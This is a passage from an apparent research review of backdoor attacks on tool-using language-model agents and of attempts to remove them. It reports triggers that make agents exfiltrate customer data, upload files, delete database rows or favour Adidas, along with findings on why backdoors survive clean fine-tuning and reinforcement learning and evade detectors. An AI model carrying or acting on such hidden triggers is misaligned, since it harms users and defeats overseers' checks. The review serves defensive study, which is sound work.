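In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in *q*. The agent may misbehave from the first step or only later. For example, when a user asks it to delete one file, it may open the right folder and then delete everything in it. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in one of the results *oⱼ*, so the agent works normally up to step *j* and misbehaves afterwards. The suspect coding agent has this kind of backdoor, because it finds the comment in a file it has opened. In a Thought-Attack, the attacker changes the intermediate steps but leaves the final answer correct.

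The classification has no separate category for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent, but a trigger could appear there too. Developers often put the date in the system prompt, so a backdoor triggered by the year, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, could be active at every step of every task.

Yang and colleagues tested the first two attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. In the Query-Attack, the agent was meant to search only for Adidas products whenever a customer asked for sneakers. In the Observation-Attack, it was meant to search normally but buy Adidas whenever Adidas sneakers appeared in the results. The table compares agents trained on 50 poisoned trajectories with agents trained on 50 clean ones for the same kind of request. The last column gives a score for how well the purchase met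 the request.

| Test and agent | Attacker's choice (ASR, %) | Tasks completed (%) | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack, clean agent | 0 | 84 | 61.8 |
| Query-Attack, backdoored agent | 100 | 94 | 48.3 |
| Observation-Attack, clean agent | 7 | 86 | 54.8 |
| Observation-Attack, backdoored agent | 78 | 89 | 40.0 |

The backdoored agents completed slightly more tasks than the clean ones, so a test that counted completed tasks would have missed the attack. Buying Adidas sneakers, which the clean agent also did in 7% of the Observation-Attack tests, was harmful only because the backdoored agent ignored products that suited the customer better. Ordinary customers would also trigger this backdoor without knowing it, because the trigger is a common word or product.

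For the Thought-Attack, Yang and colleagues trained an agent to use one particular translation tool out of three. The agent succeeded about as often as a clean agent. But a single call lets whoever runs the tool read the text, and a defender who checks only the translation will find nothing wrong with it.

Attacking an agent is also harder in some ways. With the same number of poisoned trajectories, the trigger in the search results worked less reliably than the one in the request.

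### Which assumptions are at risk

The following objections come from how each method works. They are reasoning, not evidence, and some may matter little in practice.

BEEAR requires the defender to define unwanted output. For seven of the eight models in *BEEAR*, that definition was the single word "Sure", a typical opening for an answer that complies with a harmful request. A malicious tool call has no typical opening, and may differ from a legitimate one only in the address it sends a file to. *BEEAR* acknowledges that the method may be less effective when the defender's examples don't cover the attacker's aim, such as producing specific web addresses. The method also applies its artificial shift to the last five tokens of the input, which may poorly imitate the effect of a trigger in a comment that the agent read thousands of tokens earlier.

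CROW relies on triggers causing abrupt changes between layers, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small set of poisoned examples. A backdoored agent learns from whole trajectories, and its malicious command has the same format as its ordinary ones, so the change may be less abrupt. Agents also switch constantly between prose, code and tool results. If this switching also causes abrupt changes, CROW will penalise ordinary work.

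Choosing the strength of CROW's penalty is also a problem. Against one refusal backdoor, CROW left an attack success rate of 19.6% at the original setting and less than 3% with a stronger penalty. Finding that the original setting was too weak required testing with the trigger, which a defender may not know.

SANDE needs an observed malicious response and learns a substitute trigger that reproduces that response. An agent's malicious command may contain different file names and addresses each time, so one observed command may not represent the rest. SANDE puts the substitute trigger in front of the prompt, but an agent's real trigger can be anywhere in a long trajectory.

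Some evidence from chat models suggests that the trigger's position affects removal. The *BEEAR* paper tested a baseline that searches for a substitute trigger at the end of the prompt and trains against it. When the real trigger was also at the end and had the same length as the substitute, the attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 3.3%. When the real trigger was at the start, the rate fell only from 76.7% to 71.7%. The baseline relies on a similar idea to SANDE, though it is a different method.

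NEEDLE averages activations over a whole response. Suppose the agent writes 380 tokens of reasoning and then a 20-token upload command. The command makes up only 5% of the average, so if the backdoor affects nothing else, ordinary differences in the reasoning may hide its effect. The defender could average over the command alone, but would also need to stop the comparison after that step. An agent that uploads a file receives different results from one that runs a test script, so their later activations will differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

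NEEDLE also protects only the directions that control refusal. Its edits against code injection suppressed directions related to words such as "KEY" and "SECRET", which a coding agent may need to handle passwords properly.

Pruning relies on the backdoor using weights that the agent can do without. But an upload command depends on knowledge of file paths and network tools that the agent needs for ordinary work. The backdoor may add little more than a decision to issue the command at the wrong moment. However, Zeng and colleagues found that dirty-label attacks created internal features that responded mainly to the trigger. If poisoned trajectories also create such features, it may be possible to prune them. The same considerations apply to BD-VAX.

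The method that Wang, Lin and colleagues used on diffusion models may be the least affected. In this method, the student copies what the suspect model does without the trigger. For the coding agent, the defender could take a partly completed trajectory, delete the comment and record what the suspect model does next. This supplies the right action for each situation, but only if the defender knows the trigger and can delete it without changing the task. Deleting every Adidas product from a page of search results, however, would change what the agent should buy.

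### What researchers have tested

The next table shows where researchers have tested these methods. It covers the papers that introduced the five specialised methods, some earlier tests of clean fine-tuning, and a test of several defences in *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Fixed text or chat answers | Code or open-ended answers | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Harmful chat answers: *BEEAR* | Unsafe code: *BEEAR* | No test in *BEEAR* |
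| CROW | Insults and refusals: *CROW* | Code injection: *CROW*. Recommendations and false claims: *AutoBackdoor* | No test in *CROW* or *AutoBackdoor* |
| SANDE | A fixed insult: Li, Chen and colleagues | No test by Li, Chen and colleagues | No test by Li, Chen and colleagues |
| BD-VAX | Insults and refusals: Li and Kim | Code injection: Li and Kim | No test by Li and Kim |
| NEEDLE | Insults and refusals: Kim and colleagues | Fake API keys: Kim and colleagues | No test by Kim and colleagues |
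| Clean fine-tuning | Film reviews: Cui and colleagues | Fake API keys: Kim and colleagues. Recommendations and false claims: *AutoBackdoor* | Software repair: Zhan and colleagues |

None of these papers tests BEEAR, CROW, SANDE, BD-VAX or NEEDLE on an agent that calls tools, although a test may exist elsewhere.

The code tests are also easier than they may seem. CROW tested a backdoor that always inserted the same line, which printed the word "pwned". It reduced the attack success rate to 0.9% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.0% on a 13-billion-parameter one. NEEDLE's code test used a fixed fake key. Both backdoors produce fixed text, which makes them more like a backdoor that outputs a set insult than one that changes which tool an agent chooses.

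BEEAR's code test had a more varied target, the security flaws from *Sleeper Agents*. Unsafe programs fell from 8 out of 17 to none. However, the defenders trained against 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender would not have. With only 17 programs tested, the true rate of unsafe code could still be as high as about 16%.

*AutoBackdoor* gives a better idea of how removal works when the target is open-ended. Li, Li and colleagues used an agent to choose natural-sounding triggers, write poisoned examples and fine-tune a model on them. The backdoored model was an ordinary text model, so the experiments don't test removal on agents. In one task, the trigger "fast food" made the model recommend McDonald's. In the other, a trigger made it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company.

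The table gives the ASR (%) for Llama-3.1-8B after 200 poisoned examples. The figures for handcrafted triggers are averages over four older attacks on the same tasks.

| Defence | Recommendation, handcrafted triggers | Recommendation, agent's trigger | False claim, handcrafted triggers | False claim, agent's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 96.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 73.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
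| Pruning | 70.5 | 71.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| CleanGen | 70.9 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| CROW | 78.0 | 89.8 | 75.4 | 93.1 |

No defence brought the rate below 64% for any of the attacks. CROW did worst against the agent's triggers, leaving rates of 89.8% and 93.1%, and it also lowered the models' scores on ordinary requests. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that natural triggers and responses cause no abrupt change between layers. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the concern about using CROW on agents.

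Natural triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because between 64% and 86% of the attacks with handcrafted triggers also still worked after CROW. Clean fine-tuning and pruning did about as well against natural triggers as against handcrafted ones, or slightly better. The open-ended targets may have mattered more than the triggers, though the defences' settings could also have contributed.

The false claims are the stronger evidence, because an unpoisoned model would be very unlikely to call McDonald's an AI company. But it might well recommend McDonald's to someone who asks about fast food, so some of the remaining "attacks" in the first task may be ordinary answers.

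In a third task, Li, Li and colleagues trained a model to give favourable reviews to academic papers that contained a trigger. ASR reached only 56%, even when half of the training examples were poisoned. They suggest that the length of the papers reduced the trigger's influence. An agent's long trajectories might weaken triggers too, although the attacks in WebShop worked well.

The closest evidence on agents concerns detection. Yang and colleagues applied DAN, a detector that looks for unusual internal activations, to their shopping agents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean samples, DAN missed at least 95% of the attacked ones, and it still missed about 83% or more when told at which step the trigger appeared. They attribute these misses to the short malicious phrase being hidden in a long passage of reasoning.

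*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different signal, taken from CleanGen, which relies on a backdoored model giving unusually high probabilities to the attacker's words. In the agents tested, the difference in probability between those words and others was small and inconsistent. In the preprint, a version of the test separated clean from attacked runs only modestly better than chance. These results show that signals from text models can become much weaker in agents. Removal could still work, because a removal method does not have to detect individual attacks.

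### Faults that weight repair cannot reach

*BackdoorAgent* is a benchmark for attacks on three parts of an agent: planning, memory and tools. Its agents answer questions, write code, use websites or make driving decisions. At each step *t*, the agent produces a plan *pₜ*, retrieves records *mₜ* from memory and receives tool results *oₜ*. It then adds them to its context *xₜ*, the text it can see:

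*xₜ*₊₁ = *xₜ* ∪ {*pₜ*, *mₜ*, *oₜ*}.

The effect of a trigger can persist across steps. If the agent retrieves a poisoned record at step 2, the record is still in its context when it makes a plan at step 3, and both the record and the plan can affect its next tool call.

The abstract reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks on GPT models. The paper's results show that these figures are average attack success rates, which measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps the trigger persisted.

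The averages cover two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and leave out the web task. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini rarely worked on that task, and including those results would lower the three figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The planning figure depends on a single attack, BadChain. The tool figure combines two very different results, about 88% for AdvAgent and 33% for DemonAgent.

Feng and colleagues carried out the attacks by altering what the planning, memory or tool component returned. They could not edit the weights of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they attacked, so those models had no backdoor to remove. BadAgent may be an exception, because the original version of that attack plants a backdoor in the agent's policy. Feng and colleagues tested it only on open models, where it succeeded in 7% to 27% of cases.

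As these examples show, whether weight repair can help depends on where the malicious response is stored, not on where the trigger is.

| Trigger appears in | Malicious response is stored in | Example | What the defender should repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Model's weights | Query-Attack | The weights |
| User's request | Memory store | AgentPoison | The memory store |
| Tool result | Model's weights | Observation-Attack, suspect coding agent | The weights |
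| Tool result | The tool or web page | AdvAgent | The tool, or the agent's access to it |
| Plan | The planning component outside the model | BadChain | The planning component |

Partial cleaning of a memory store may not be enough. For GPT models, memory attacks succeeded on average 53% of the time when a tenth of the store was poisoned, 78% when a fifth was poisoned and 98% when half was. Attacks could still succeed most of the time after a defender deleted half of the poisoned records.

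In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agents into seven layers, including the model, memory and tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

But the model affects whether such an attack succeeds. In *BackdoorAgent*, planning attacks had an average ASR of 10% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 44% on the GPT models. Further training might therefore make a model less likely to follow a poisoned plan or record, though it wouldn't remove the poisoned material.

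The two kinds of fault can also occur together. A backdoored agent that saves its plans to memory may save a malicious one after reading the trigger. Repairing the weights would not delete that plan, and the repaired model could retrieve it in a later task. The company with the suspect coding agent should therefore discard everything the agent saved before the repair.

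## What ordinary training and pruning do to backdoored agents

Clean fine-tuning is the repair a company is most likely to apply to a suspect agent, since the company would often train the agent on its own tasks anyway. At least four studies have tested it on agents that call tools, and one of them also tested pruning. In three, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 90% or more after clean fine-tuning. In the fourth, it fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

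### Studies in which the backdoor survived

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of the four, planted backdoors in three agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters and tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removed them in two kinds of task. In one, the agent operated a Linux computer, and the phrase "you know" after a request made it download and run a script. In the other, it shopped online, and a particular listing in the search results made it buy the listed product.

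Wang, Xue and colleagues used QLoRA for both the attack and the repair. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model, and here it trained only some of the layers. A defender would not normally know which layers the attacker had changed, so the researchers tested the repair with and without that knowledge. On the computer task, average ASR went from 98.3% to 100% with the knowledge and to 96.7% without it. On the shopping task, average ASR was 94.4% after the repair in both cases, about the same as before.

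The experiment was probably very small. The rates on the computer task are all multiples of 5%, so there were probably about 20 test cases. Those on the shopping task are multiples of about 2.8%, so there were probably about 36. Test cases made up a tenth of the data and clean training trajectories three-tenths, so the defender would have had only about 60 clean trajectories for the computer task and 110 for the shopping task.

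Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a backdoored agent on general conversation instead of agent trajectories. The agent used Llama-3-8B to operate a database, and the word "update" in a request made it delete rows from the database table it was updating. The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) after each pass through the data.

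| Number of chats | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

Training on more chats or for more passes helped only slightly. Li, Liang and colleagues had already included 2,000 ShareGPT chats in the attacker's training data to stop the agent from becoming too specialised, so the agent learned the backdoor alongside the same kind of material that the defender later used to try to remove it. Chats from another source might have had more effect.

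Li, Liang and colleagues also tried pruning on agents for three tasks. For each task, they tested one backdoor that appeared only in the agent's actions and another that also appeared in its written reasoning. This table gives each backdoor's ASR (%) after pruning.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 77 and 70 | 69 and 74 |
| Database | 96 and 96 | 97 and 95 |
| Shopping | 99 and 98 | 88 and 92 |

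They do not give the ASR before pruning, so the size of the effect is unclear. A separate test gives indirect evidence. In it, they left the weights alone and had the agent rephrase each request before acting on it. The action-only backdoor on the operating-system task then had an ASR of 90% with Mistral-7B, compared with 77% after pruning. Rephrasing is unlikely to have made the attack stronger, so pruning probably weakened this backdoor a little.

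The pruning was also mild. It removed 20% of near-zero weights, which contribute little to any behaviour. These results are therefore weak evidence about heavier or better-targeted pruning of agents.

ReAgent, the defence the paper proposes, leaves the backdoor in the weights and tries to detect attacks as they happen. The agent checks whether each action matches the reasoning it has just written, and whether its reasoning as a whole matches the user's request. For the Llama database agent, these checks missed 10% of attacks when the backdoor appeared in both the reasoning and the actions, and 33% when it appeared only in the actions. For a shopping agent with an Adidas backdoor like the one Yang and colleagues built, they missed 37% and 48% respectively. Buying Adidas is consistent with a request for sneakers, so there was often no mismatch to detect.

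Boisvert and colleagues gave the defender more data. In their first experiment, the agents served simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of tool use with a retail and an airline section. The researchers used retail examples to plant a backdoor that made the agents send a customer's data to an outside server when the customer's record contained a privacy notice. They then trained the agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 were airline trajectories and the rest showed general tool use.

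On 25 airline tasks, the reported attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% after clean training. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, ASR was 100% when only LoRA matrices were trained, with 500 or 1,000 clean examples. The result for the 3-billion-parameter agent is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere gives its ASR on airline tasks as 54.6% before any clean training. Practice on airline tasks may have helped the agent get as far as reading the customer's record, or the two figures may come from different tests.

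The second experiment used WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Hidden text on a page made the agent send the user's goal to an outside server. The defender trained the agent on what seemed to be ideal data, the 45,000 web-browsing steps from its original training set with all the poisoned examples removed. ASR was still 100% afterward.

### Coding agents after longer training

Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with the coding agents whose trigger is a leftover test comment. They planted the backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained each one as an unsuspecting developer might. The clean data consisted of 5,000 trajectories in which an agent successfully repaired software, all on tasks absent from the attacker's data. Training ran for 3,000 updates of 8 trajectories each.

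The agents then went through 150 updates of reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. The next table gives the ASR on 100 partly completed trajectories with the comment in a random position, and the share of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks that each agent solved.

| | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the suspect model (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ASR after clean fine-tuning (%) | 8 | 20 | 7 |
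| ASR after reinforcement learning (%) | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Tasks solved by the original model (%) | 0 | 0 | 33.7 |
| Tasks solved by the suspect model (%) | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Tasks solved after clean fine-tuning (%) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Tasks solved after reinforcement learning (%) | 6.7 | 9.0 | 4.7 |

Each attack success rate comes from only 100 cases, so a measured 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and 20% with a rate of 13% to 29%. The gap between the 3B and 30B models could therefore be due to chance, though the 7B model probably did keep more of its backdoor. The agents never uploaded anything in 100 matching cases without the comment.

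These rates may also be lower than a working agent's, because Zhan and colleagues had the agent choose the most probable token at each position. If the upload was the second most likely command, it would not appear in the test, but an agent that samples its output could still issue it.

The agents' low task scores are a more serious limitation. The best agent solved 27 of the 300 tasks, and planting the backdoor had cut the number the 30B model solved from 101 to 20. A company would probably notice such a loss and reject the model. An attacker who damaged the model less might produce a backdoor that responds differently to clean training, and the experiment doesn't show how a capable coding agent would behave.

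Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more training would fully remove the backdoor from the 7B model. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then took a model saved near the end of that run and trained it for 3,100 updates on 4,871 trajectories from new tasks, after which ASR was 2%.

Training on new data therefore seems to have worked much better than repeating the old data. But the agent had failed the task in the new trajectories, whereas it had succeeded in all the original ones. The comparison run on the old data also lasted only 800 updates, during which ASR stayed at 16%. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remained useful after learning from so many failures, so the 2% ASR could partly reflect a milder version of the damage in Repair B.

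ASR after clean fine-tuning was higher in an earlier version of the experiment, at 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The earlier version used the same training procedure but divided the data less strictly, so the attacker's and developer's examples overlapped slightly. The overlap could have helped the backdoor survive, but the two versions also used different training examples.

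### Reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning

For reinforcement learning, these studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the average for that task. Zhan and colleagues gave a full score for solving the task and partial credit for code that resembled the correct solution.

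As the table shows, this changed ASR by no more than 1 percentage point when the comment was in a random position. When the comment was at the first possible point in the trajectory, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but six more successful attacks in 100 cases could be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, with the comment in the same early position, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

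One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes an agent better at issuing all commands, including malicious ones. This doesn't fit the 30B model, which solved slightly fewer tasks after the training. Zhan and colleagues consider the cause of the increases unresolved, and it is unclear whether repeating the training would produce them again.

Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor still at full strength also persisted through training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter retail agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, but its ASR barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%.

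As in clean fine-tuning, the trigger never appeared, so the reward had no backdoored behaviour to discourage. Boisvert and colleagues point out that even if the trigger did appear, a reward based only on the outcome would not penalise a data leak, because an agent can send a customer's data away and still complete the customer's request. A developer would also need to check the agent's individual steps.

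Small weight changes may also help explain why the backdoors persisted. Zhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at one-hundredth of the learning rate they used for clean fine-tuning, with a twentieth as many updates. A much longer run might weaken a backdoor further, but defenders have little reason to count on that, because the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded safe and helpful answers.

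### How one training step changes a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, because the backdoor shares weights with the model's ordinary skills. Zhan and colleagues use a single training step to show what determines which happens. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, the average of −log *p*(target response | input with trigger). The lower this loss, the more reliably the trigger works. Let θ be the model's weights, *b* the gradient of the backdoor loss, and *c* the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean examples. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases.

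A clean training step moves the weights against *c*. With learning rate η, the new weights are

θ′ = θ − η*c*.

For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. Therefore

*L*(θ′) ≈ *L*(θ) + *b*ᵀ(θ′ − θ) = *L*(θ) − η*b*ᵀ*c*.

Clean training weakens the backdoor when *b*ᵀ*c* is negative, because subtracting a negative number raises the backdoor loss, but it makes the trigger more reliable when *b*ᵀ*c* is positive.

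Suppose a model has only two weights, with *b* = (1, 2), a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor loss of 0.50. The model then gives the target response with a probability of *e*^(−0.50), or about 61%. The table covers three possible clean gradients. The step is far larger than in real training so that the numbers are easy to follow.

| Effect for the defender | *c* | *b*ᵀ*c* | New backdoor loss | New probability of target response |
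|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | (2, −3) | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 41% |
| Neutral | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Harmful | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 90% |

In all three cases, the step lowers the first weight by 0.2, which on its own would strengthen the backdoor. The outcome depends on how the clean examples change the second weight. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate *b*, so cannot tell which case applies.

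Zhan and colleagues divided *b*ᵀ*c* by the length of *b* and called the result gradient compatibility. It was negative for all three suspect models, at −0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B. Clean training should therefore have weakened the backdoor in each model, and it did. The 7B model had the value closest to zero and also kept the highest ASR.

The 7B model also had the strongest backdoor of the three, so compatibility cannot fully explain the result. Zhan and colleagues define strength as −log *L*, apart from a small constant. A model that gives the target response with 99% probability has a strength of 4.6, and one that gives it with 99.999% probability has a strength of 11.5. Both would have an ASR of about 100%, so a defender who measured only ASR would think the backdoors equally strong. The formula suggests that strong backdoors last longer because *b*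 is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give the target response, so a clean step has little effect on the backdoor whatever the step's direction.

Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of strength by making versions of one backdoored model with different strengths and nearly equal compatibility, then giving each the same clean training. Afterward, the weakest still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 23%, and the strongest up to 95%. In a similar comparison at roughly constant strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so these comparisons separate them only approximately.

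An attacker who prepares the model for later training can preserve more of the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the 7B model was 74% with this preparation and 20% without it.

The formula describes one small training step, and the gradients change as training continues. It predicts changes in the loss, not the attack success rate (ASR), which may stay at 100% for a long time as the loss rises, then fall quickly. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the update depends on rewards for whole attempts.

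### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares the clean training in the four studies, omitting the LoRA runs by Boisvert and colleagues. Some update counts are estimates based on the amount of data, the number of passes and the batch size (the number of examples in each update). Learning rates are in millionths.

| Study and agent | Clean data | Updates | Learning rate | ASR afterwards (%) |
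|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xue and colleagues, computer and shopping | Trajectories from the same tasks | Not reported | Not reported | 90–100 |
| Li, Liang and colleagues, database | General chats | Not reported | 10 | 93–98 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Mostly general tool use | About 60–310 | 1 | Above 90 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | The original training data, without the poison | Up to about 700 | 10–20 | 100 |
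| Zhan and colleagues, coding | Trajectories from new tasks | 3,000 | 50 | 7–20 |

The most obvious difference between the database and coding agents is the type of data. Chats contain no tool calls, and their gradients may be largely unrelated to those of a backdoor that deletes database rows, as in the neutral case above. But relevant data is not enough by itself. Wang, Xue and colleagues used trajectories from the right tasks, and Boisvert and colleagues used the web agent's own training data, but neither removed the backdoor. None of the four studies compared chats and trajectories on the same agent, and the database result is confounded by chats that the attacker had already used.

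The number of updates fits the results better, since the coding agents had by far the most updates among the agents whose counts are known or estimated. But it doesn't fully explain them either, because doubling the updates on the same trajectories lowered the 7B coding agent's attack success rate by only 3 percentage points.

The learning rate matters in combination with the number of updates. With the optimisers that developers normally use, one update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Multiplying the two gives a crude upper limit on how far training could move any weight:

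- coding agents, clean fine-tuning: 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15
- web agents: 700 × 0.00001 to 0.00002 = 0.007 to 0.014
- customer service agents: 310 × 0.000001 = 0.0003
- coding agents, reinforcement learning: 150 × 0.0000005 = 0.000075.

The one kind of training that greatly reduced ASR used a maximum learning rate at least ten times higher than the others. This agrees with earlier evidence from other models that larger weight changes and higher learning rates help remove backdoors. It would also explain why thousands of clean examples had so little effect on the customer service agents. But the studies also differ in their models, backdoors and data, so the pattern does not prove that a higher learning rate would have removed the other backdoors.

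The choice of layers to train seems less important, though the evidence is poor. Wang, Xue and colleagues made the only direct comparison. Clean training had almost no effect whether or not the defender knew which layers had been attacked, so the comparison cannot show whether knowing them helps. Boisvert and colleagues trained every weight in one set of experiments and only LoRA matrices in another, and the backdoor survived both, but the two sets also used different amounts of data and different learning rates.

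Backdoor strength is the explanation with the best experimental support, because Zhan and colleagues varied it while keeping the clean training the same. The range they found, from 23% to 95%, is wide enough to cover most of the disagreement between the studies. The other three studies poisoned a quarter of the training examples for the web agents and half for the rest, which could have produced very strong backdoors. But they report only ASR, which was already close to 100% for most of the agents, so nobody knows how strong their backdoors were compared with the coding agents'.

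The results also suggest that it matters whether the clean data is new to the model. Once a model has learned a set of examples well, its gradient on them is small, so *c* in the formula above is close to zero, and further training on those examples can neither remove the backdoor nor strengthen it. This would explain why repeating the same data had little effect on the 7B coding agent, while new trajectories had a large one. It would also explain why the seemingly ideal data failed for the web agents, which had already trained on those same browsing steps when they acquired the backdoor.

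The database agent had already been trained on similar chats. Two of the three models in *BadAgent* came from the same project as the dataset and had probably been trained on its examples too. The customer service agents are the exception, since their clean examples were mostly new, but their very low learning rate could explain their result. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, and the one direct comparison, by Zhan and colleagues, also varied whether the trajectories were successful.

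Finally, the studies measured ASR differently. Boisvert and colleagues ran the agent through the whole task and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the data at any point, while Zhan and colleagues checked only the agent's next action. A weakened backdoor that fails at one step might succeed at a later one while the trigger is still in the agent's context, so the coding agents' rates could be higher over a full task.

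A proper test would start from a single backdoored agent, change one factor at a time, and measure ASR the same way throughout. Until someone does this, the company with the suspect coding agent has only rough guidance. It should prefer trajectories from its own private projects, which the model's supplier is unlikely to have used, and train for thousands of updates at an ordinary fine-tuning learning rate. It can add new tasks when the model has little left to learn from the old ones. If it then applies reinforcement learning to improve the agent, it should assume that this does not remove whatever was left of the backdoor.

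## Installing a known backdoor and then unlearning it

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't include it in training examples. They can instead install a second backdoor in the suspect model, with a trigger they choose, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes this will also remove the unknown backdoor. Researchers have tried this on both text models and agents that call tools, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether a removal method carries over from one to the other.

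Call the unknown backdoor A and the defensive backdoor B. The procedure has two steps:

1. Install B by fine-tuning the suspect model on prompts that contain B's trigger, each paired with a response that the defender has chosen.
2. Unlearn B by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain B's trigger, each paired with a normal response. This is overwrite training, applied to B.

For B, the company with the suspect coding agent could use a made-up ticket number as the trigger and a command that prints a fixed word as the target behaviour. After the first step, the agent would print the word whenever it opened a file containing the ticket number. In the second step, the company would train it to continue the repair instead. Neither step requires the trigger comment or the upload command. Unlike the backdoors that BD-VAX plants in copies of the model, B goes into the suspect model itself, and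 the defender doesn't have to locate anything.

### Why unlearning one backdoor might remove another

The formula for a single training step shows what the method depends on. Let *b* be the gradient of A's backdoor loss, as before, and let *u* be the gradient of the training loss in the second step. One update with learning rate η changes A's loss from *L* to approximately

*L* − η*b*ᵀ*u*.

A becomes weaker when *b*ᵀ*u* is negative, meaning that the weight changes that correct B also make A's target response less likely. This is plausible if the two backdoors work through the same weights. If they use different weights, *b*ᵀ*u* will be close to zero, and unlearning B will have little effect on A.

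Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for signs of such sharing. Let *hₗ*(*x*) be the model's activation at layer *l* on the last token of prompt *x*, and τ(*x*) the prompt with a trigger. They calculated the average change that each trigger causes,

*cₗ*(τ) = average over *x* of [*hₗ*(τ(*x*)) − *hₗ*(*x*)],

and then the cosine of the angle between the changes for two different triggers. All the backdoors made a chat model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

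Two backdoors could have similar activations just because they produce the same kind of answer. Iwahana and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. First, they found that the two triggers changed the activations in similar ways even when they led to clearly different answers, but this happened on only 4 of 99 prompts. Second, on 16 prompts, they compared the triggers with a string that makes a safety-trained model comply without any backdoor. All three led to nearly the same answers, but the activation changes from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled those from the string. These samples are small. Both backdoors were also trained into the model in the same run, so a backdoor that a defender adds later might have less in common with the attacker's.

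In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, which they call overwriting. They installed two new triggers in models that already had a backdoor, training the models to answer "What can I say" to either. The old trigger then began to produce this answer too. In one example, a Llama 2 model gave hacking instructions when a request contained the attacker's trigger. After the installation it replied "What can I say?", and after the unlearning it refused.

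The old trigger also came to depend on different parts of that model. Lin and colleagues disrupted one attention head at a time by making it attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Before the installation, disrupting a head in layer 5 or 11 reduced the trigger's success rate by 97% on average. Afterwards, the reduction fell to about 20% in those layers and rose from below 30% to between 85% and 96% in layers 4, 6 and 7.

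If overwriting is the main cause, installing B replaces A's response with B's, and unlearning B replaces that with a normal response. A and B need not have shared anything beforehand. If the main cause is a shared mechanism, A may remain at full strength after B is installed and disappear only when B is unlearned. Both causes can contribute, and which one matters more affects how a defender should choose B.

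### Results on text models

Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, strengthens the overwriting with an extra term in the first step. It minimises

*I* + α*K*,

where *I* is the ordinary training loss for installing the two defensive triggers while preserving clean performance, and *K* measures how far apart the final-layer activations for the two triggers are. The weight α is a power of ten that brings the two terms to a similar size at the start. If *I* starts at 2 and *K* at 300, α is 0.01 and the second term starts at 3. The term covers only the defender's triggers, but Lin and colleagues expect the resulting cluster to draw in the unknown trigger as well.

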